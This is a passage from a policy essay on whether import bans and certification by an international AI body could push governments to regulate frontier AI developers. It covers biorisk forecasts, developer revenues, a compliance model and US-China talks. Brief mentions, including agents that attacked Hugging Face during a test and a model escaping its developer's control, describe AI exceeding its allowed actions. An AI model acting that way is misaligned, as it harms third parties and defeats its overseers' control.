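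The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). Their median estimate was a 0.3% chance each year of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI model matched a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model had already done so when the study came out. An annual risk of 1.5% means about a 14% chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years, compared with 3% at the lower rate. These estimates are opinions about something that has hardly ever happened, so the fivefold increase is probably more informative than either figure.

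It is much clearer how such an epidemic would spread. Thailand confirmed the first covid case outside China on 13 January 2020, and within three months the virus had reached nearly every country. New Zealand closed its border to most travellers that March and later went 102 days without detecting any local transmission. A country could try to keep out an engineered pathogen in the same way, by keeping out people, but refusing foreign AI would not help.

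The experts thought that safeguards on AI models, combined with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, could bring the annual risk back down to about 0.4%. Those measures would have to work wherever the attacker obtained the model and the DNA, which might be far from the people who fell ill.

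## Whether exclusion would reach the states and firms that matter, in time

An import ban can reduce harm that crosses borders without trade only by changing what foreign developers do, so it matters where those developers are and who pays them. Most of the strongest general-purpose models come from the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 other jurisdictions, including the EU, that matter as markets and rule-makers but host no frontier developer. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada train general-purpose models, but neither meets the study's threshold for a frontier developer, which is taken from California law.

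Each of these jurisdictions has to govern models made by companies that, in the study's words, "it cannot license or tax". It can still refuse to buy from them, which is why exclusion appeals to such governments. Whether refusing would influence the developers depends on how much they need foreign customers.

### What foreign customers are worth

A coalition of countries without the United States could account for most consumer use of Claude and still control only a minority of Anthropic's income. In September 2025, nearly 80% of consumer use was outside the United States, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). But the United States provided nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's $4.6 billion in sales in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The shares differ because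 most of the money comes from businesses that pay according to how much they use.

The threat of losing even that minority is weaker while the company is growing so fast. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. If the foreign share was still about a third, losing every foreign customer would have cut revenue roughly to the previous quarter's level.

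Anthropic could also have paid for the loss of a third of its sales, which is about $23 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. It had about $132 billion in cash and accessible investments at the end of June (Muppidi and Hirsch, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, 2026). In November it was preparing to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). That would raise at least $56 billion, more than two years of the lost sales.

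Anthropic would still fight hard to keep its foreign customers. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, reports that the company owes $69.8 billion in the year from 30 September 2026 under purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. At its third-quarter rate, it would earn about that much in a year. With such large fixed bills, Anthropic couldn't comfortably lose a third of its sales, and its executives would probably press the US government to get the ban lifted.

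OpenAI has put off its stock market listing until next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so it has not yet had to publish a prospectus like Anthropic's. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra. The United States has about 340 million people, so roughly two-thirds or more of those users must live elsewhere. But judging by Claude's figures, the share of users abroad may not match the share of sales abroad.

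Google may have the most to lose. About half of its parent company's revenue comes from outside the United States, mostly from advertising, and Google can build its Gemini models into its search engine and office software. A coalition that banned every product containing Gemini would threaten far more than Google's income from AI. Google could respond by offering those countries a search engine without Gemini, unless the ban covered everything the company sells.

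Chinese developers differ widely in how much they depend on foreign sales. MiniMax, a Shanghai company that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, earned more than 70% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025, so it depends on foreign customers much more than Anthropic does. But its total revenue in those months was about $53 million, roughly a fiftieth of Anthropic's. A ban could ruin MiniMax without costing China enough to make it change national policy.

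### Developers with little to lose

Some developers could ignore a ban because they don't depend on revenue from their models. Alibaba and Tencent can pay for AI research with income from their shopping, games and advertising businesses in China. A laboratory funded by a government doesn't need customers, and the government may increase its funding if other countries shut it out. China has also approved no American models, so Chinese developers don't face their strongest foreign competitors at home.

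A company that gives away its model weights has already passed up much of the income that a ban would threaten. The American company Fireworks runs Moonshot's Kimi K3 for customers on computers in the United States, according to Sacra. A ban on Kimi would cost Fireworks and Cursor money, so both would have reason to lobby against it. Moonshot would lose some sales and influence, but much of the cost would fall on the country imposing the ban.

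Market exclusion would put even less pressure on military projects, which the certification proposal leaves out, because a defence ministry has no export sales to lose. If the IAIO objected to how a civilian laboratory trained its models, the government could take over the most dangerous work as a defence project. The laboratory could then keep selling its commercial products abroad while the same engineers trained a riskier model outside the scheme. An escape from that project would endanger foreign hospitals as much as an escape from a civilian one.

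### Three governments and the same threat

The compliance condition can show how the pressure from exclusion differs between governments. A government complies if the loss it avoids, (p − q)M, is greater than the cost of complying, C, plus the strategic advantage it would give up, A.

Suppose a small state hosts one frontier company with sales of $10 billion a year. The company makes 90% of its sales abroad, and the coalition's members account for 80% of those, so M is $7.2 billion. The coalition is very likely to act, and it would readmit the state as soon as the state complied.

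Suppose that American AI companies earn $200 billion a year, 35% of it from abroad, which is close to Anthropic's share in 2025. If the coalition's members buy 60% of the foreign sales, M is $42 billion. The members are less likely to act against the United States, because their own companies rely on American models.

Finally, suppose Chinese developers sell $5 billion a year to the coalition. Its members would be willing to exclude them, but many would probably do so even if China complied, because they distrust the Chinese government. The dollar figures in the table are in billions a year and are assumptions, not estimates.

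| Government | M | p | q | Loss avoided by complying | C | Complies if A is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state with one exporter | 7.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 6.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| United States | 42 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| China | 5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 2 | Never |

The small state would almost certainly comply. A is small because the state has no realistic hope of dominating anyone with its one laboratory, and the company provides much of the state's export income. Its government might worry more that the company would move to the United States to escape the new rules.

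The United States faces a much larger loss in dollars, but that $11 billion is only a little over 1% of its annual defence spending. If its leaders thought that lighter rules helped them stay ahead of China, they could easily value that lead at more than $11 billion. The calculation also overstates the threat by counting all lost revenue as a loss, when companies that lost foreign customers could use some of the same chips and staff to serve Americans.

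Under these assumptions, China wouldn't comply even if lighter rules gave it no strategic advantage, because complying costs 2 and avoids a loss of only 1. A believable promise to readmit China would help more than a larger ban. If q fell to zero, complying would avoid a loss of 4.5, and China would comply if it valued the advantage at less than 2.5, which is still a very low value for a lead in AI.

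Exclusion therefore works best on a state that trains frontier models and is highly exposed to the threat of being shut out of the market. No such state seems to exist yet, because the countries that train these models are the least exposed.

### How large the coalition would have to be

A coalition can threaten American companies with the loss of their foreign sales at most, which total $70 billion in the example. If Washington valued its advantage at $20 billion, M would have to reach $60 billion before it complied, so the coalition would need about 86% of the foreign market. It would probably have to include the EU, Japan, India, Britain and South Korea, and none of them could decide that American AI was too useful to give up. If Washington valued the advantage at $30 billion, M would have to be $80 billion, which is more than all the foreign sales, so no coalition could succeed just by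 refusing American AI.

The ban would also hurt those countries. When the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, Key (2026) warned in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that British technology companies building on American models would fall behind if such blocks became frequent. Britain would be choosing the same disadvantage if it joined the coalition. American officials know this, which is a reason to think p is low.

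A coalition could threaten more trade by using the proposal's full rule, which covers goods with uncertified AI anywhere in their supply chains. The United States exports about $2 trillion of goods a year. If the rule affected only 5% of them, it would put $100 billion at risk, more than all the foreign AI sales in the example, and give aircraft makers and drug companies a stake in the dispute. This is probably the best answer to the claim that the United States has too little to lose. But customs officers would have to identify the affected goods, and the United States could retaliate against everything the coalition exports.

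If the United States joined, a foreign developer with Anthropic's mix of customers would lose nearly two-thirds of its sales by being shut out of the American market alone. A start-up in Canada or France could hardly hope to reach the frontier without certification. But the American government can license its own developers directly, so it wouldn't need an import ban to control them. By joining, it would already have agreed to regulate the companies that the coalition most wanted to influence.

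The same would be true of China. If both countries joined, exclusion could help stop developers from moving to places with weaker rules, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade bans did with CFC factories. Exclusion would then protect an agreement that the two largest producers had reached for other reasons, such as fear of an accident or of each other.

Many other possible members aren't ready either. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions they examined were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the 20 jurisdictions had a binding rule requiring model developers to evaluate their models. If the IAIO made such a rule a condition of certification, most potential founding governments would have to pass new laws before they could certify one another.

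### Whether Washington and Beijing would join

In September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told business leaders while in New York for the UN General Assembly that he wanted a "single set of global principles and standards" for AI. President Trump has dismissed any suggestion of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard.

The Trump administration also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Politico reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. British officials played down the effect and said the institute was still working closely with the US government and both companies. The administration's stated aim was to make sure American models were secure before anyone shared them with partners, so it objected only to Britain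 testing them first.

That leaves some room for certification, because the IAIO would judge regulators and wouldn't have to test every model itself. But its inspectors would need enough access to tell whether American reviews were any good. A government that won't let a close ally test a model until its own review is finished seems unlikely to open that review to an international body with Chinese members.

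The US and China have at least agreed to talk about AI. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry described a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*). The same summit produced an arrangement to reduce tariffs on $30 billion of trade. An American threat to exclude Chinese AI over safety could therefore become one more item in a tariff negotiation, and either side might trade it away.

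On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the dialogue had begun. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but the quotations come from a public speech in the United States. Bessent said the two countries were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, and he expected them to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. Neither the summit accounts nor his speech mentioned licences for developers or a penalty for a country that failed to regulate them.

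Even the warning channel needs some domestic regulation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the channel worked, a warning from the developer's government might give other hospitals time to disconnect their computers, without anyone having to threaten an import ban.

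Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that the United States and China can achieve together at present. He argues that the United States is ahead, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This makes A in the compliance condition large for both countries, because the United States fears losing its advantage and China doesn't want to slow down when it might be about to win.

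International checks have some support in China. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the World Internet Conference, calls for countries to coordinate safety evaluations, verification and incident reporting. Its contributors included staff of Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, but it doesn't speak for the Chinese government, and it too leaves out military AI. The report also assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI, but cautions against reading the results as a judgment or ranking of any country. A certifying body would have to judge countries and act on its judgments, and it would be much harder to get China or the United States to accept that.

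### Years of pressure, months of progress

Even if certified states overcame the political obstacles and imposed a ban tomorrow, regulators in the excluded countries would need time to hire inspectors, write rules and learn to judge training runs. India needed about fifteen months to regain its American aviation safety rating, and Kyrgyzstan's airlines spent twenty years on the European list of banned carriers.

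Making the rules also takes time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. An international agreement could easily take longer, because more governments would have to approve it.

The computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls while governments negotiate. If it keeps falling by two-thirds a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues report, it would drop to about a three-hundredth of its starting level in the five years and three months that the AI Act took. A model that required 10^26 operations when negotiations began would require about 3 × 10^23 when enforcement started, well below the 10^24 threshold in the IAIO's sample standards. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the threshold, or the finished rule would no longer cover models as capable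 as those that had worried them.

Delay reduces the incentive effect. In the earlier catastrophic-AI case, better foreign rules prevented 20% of the harm that arrives without trade, and the ban avoided 23.5 of 100 units of harm in total. If half of the harm that arrives without trade would occur before the new rules took effect, the rules could prevent only 10% of it, and the ban would avoid 14 units in total.

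A penalty also can't undo a catastrophe. The European Union could threaten tariffs in response to American steel tariffs because the United States could remove them and trade would recover. If an AI accident kills millions of people, nobody can reverse it to get a ban lifted. The developer would probably have lost most of its customers anyway, so the threat of an import ban after the accident would give it little extra reason to be careful.

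Certification partly avoids this problem because it can penalize a country before an accident happens. The IAIO could refuse a certificate to a country whose regulator was too weak to supervise frontier training, much as the FAA downgraded India for having too few inspectors. But the government would still have to respond before one of its developers made a fatal mistake, and a certifying body that audits each country every few years could miss a dangerous change at a laboratory.

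Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, with limits set in advance and a way to shut the system down. This check is better placed than a trade penalty. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so "deployment" would have to include a company's internal use of a model, and some tests would have to happen during training.

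### Standards for firms that haven't reached the frontier

Supporters of exclusion can answer that slow rules still work if governments start early enough. A company that expects to need a certificate in five years may build its laboratory to qualify, because rebuilding it later would cost more. The Montreal Protocol gave at least two years' notice of its first import ban.

Experience with European rules gives mixed evidence on whether this would happen with AI. Schwab and colleagues set out the disagreement. When the EU tightened its data protection law, many companies rebuilt their systems to comply and used them everywhere, because running a second, weaker system made no economic sense. Christoph argues that AI is different, because a developer can sell the same model worldwide and just give European customers more documents about its risks. He makes an exception for frontier models if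 the EU sets safety rules early enough, because those rules may require changes to the model itself.

Iradukunda is more optimistic about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code's safety measures apply to the model, and making a different model for each market is expensive, so companies that sign it have a reason to follow it everywhere.

Companies can limit some safety measures to one market, but not others. A company can easily add a filter that refuses more questions from users in Europe. Protecting one copy of a model's weights doesn't help Europe if an identical copy is unguarded in Texas, because thieves would take that one. A company also can't make a training run safer only for Europeans. The rules most likely to spread beyond Europe are therefore the ones that would help most with accidents and theft. But the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary,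 and Meta refused to sign it in 2025.

Early standards would be most likely to work with developers that haven't reached the frontier. Mistral and Cohere need foreign customers to grow, and their governments don't yet have a large AI lead to protect, so M is large compared with A in the compliance condition. If France and Canada adopted the IAIO's standards now, they might keep them once their companies had more powerful models, because leaving the scheme would then mean losing an established export business. A government would find the same rules much harder to accept if it waited until its national champion was about to overtake the Americans.

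Exclusion would do little about the laboratories that are already ahead. Anton Leicht, a critic of middle-power regulation whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks that the EU's enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile and that middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI at home. His advice would protect them from a faulty model in one of their hospitals, but not from a model that escapes its developer's control in California.

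Researchers at Chatham House, a British think tank, expect meaningful global coordination only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and they may be right about the politics. The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal crossed a border and did little damage, and a somewhat worse incident might push governments to act in time to prevent the next one. But if the first crisis large enough to persuade them does irreversible damage, the agreement will come too late.
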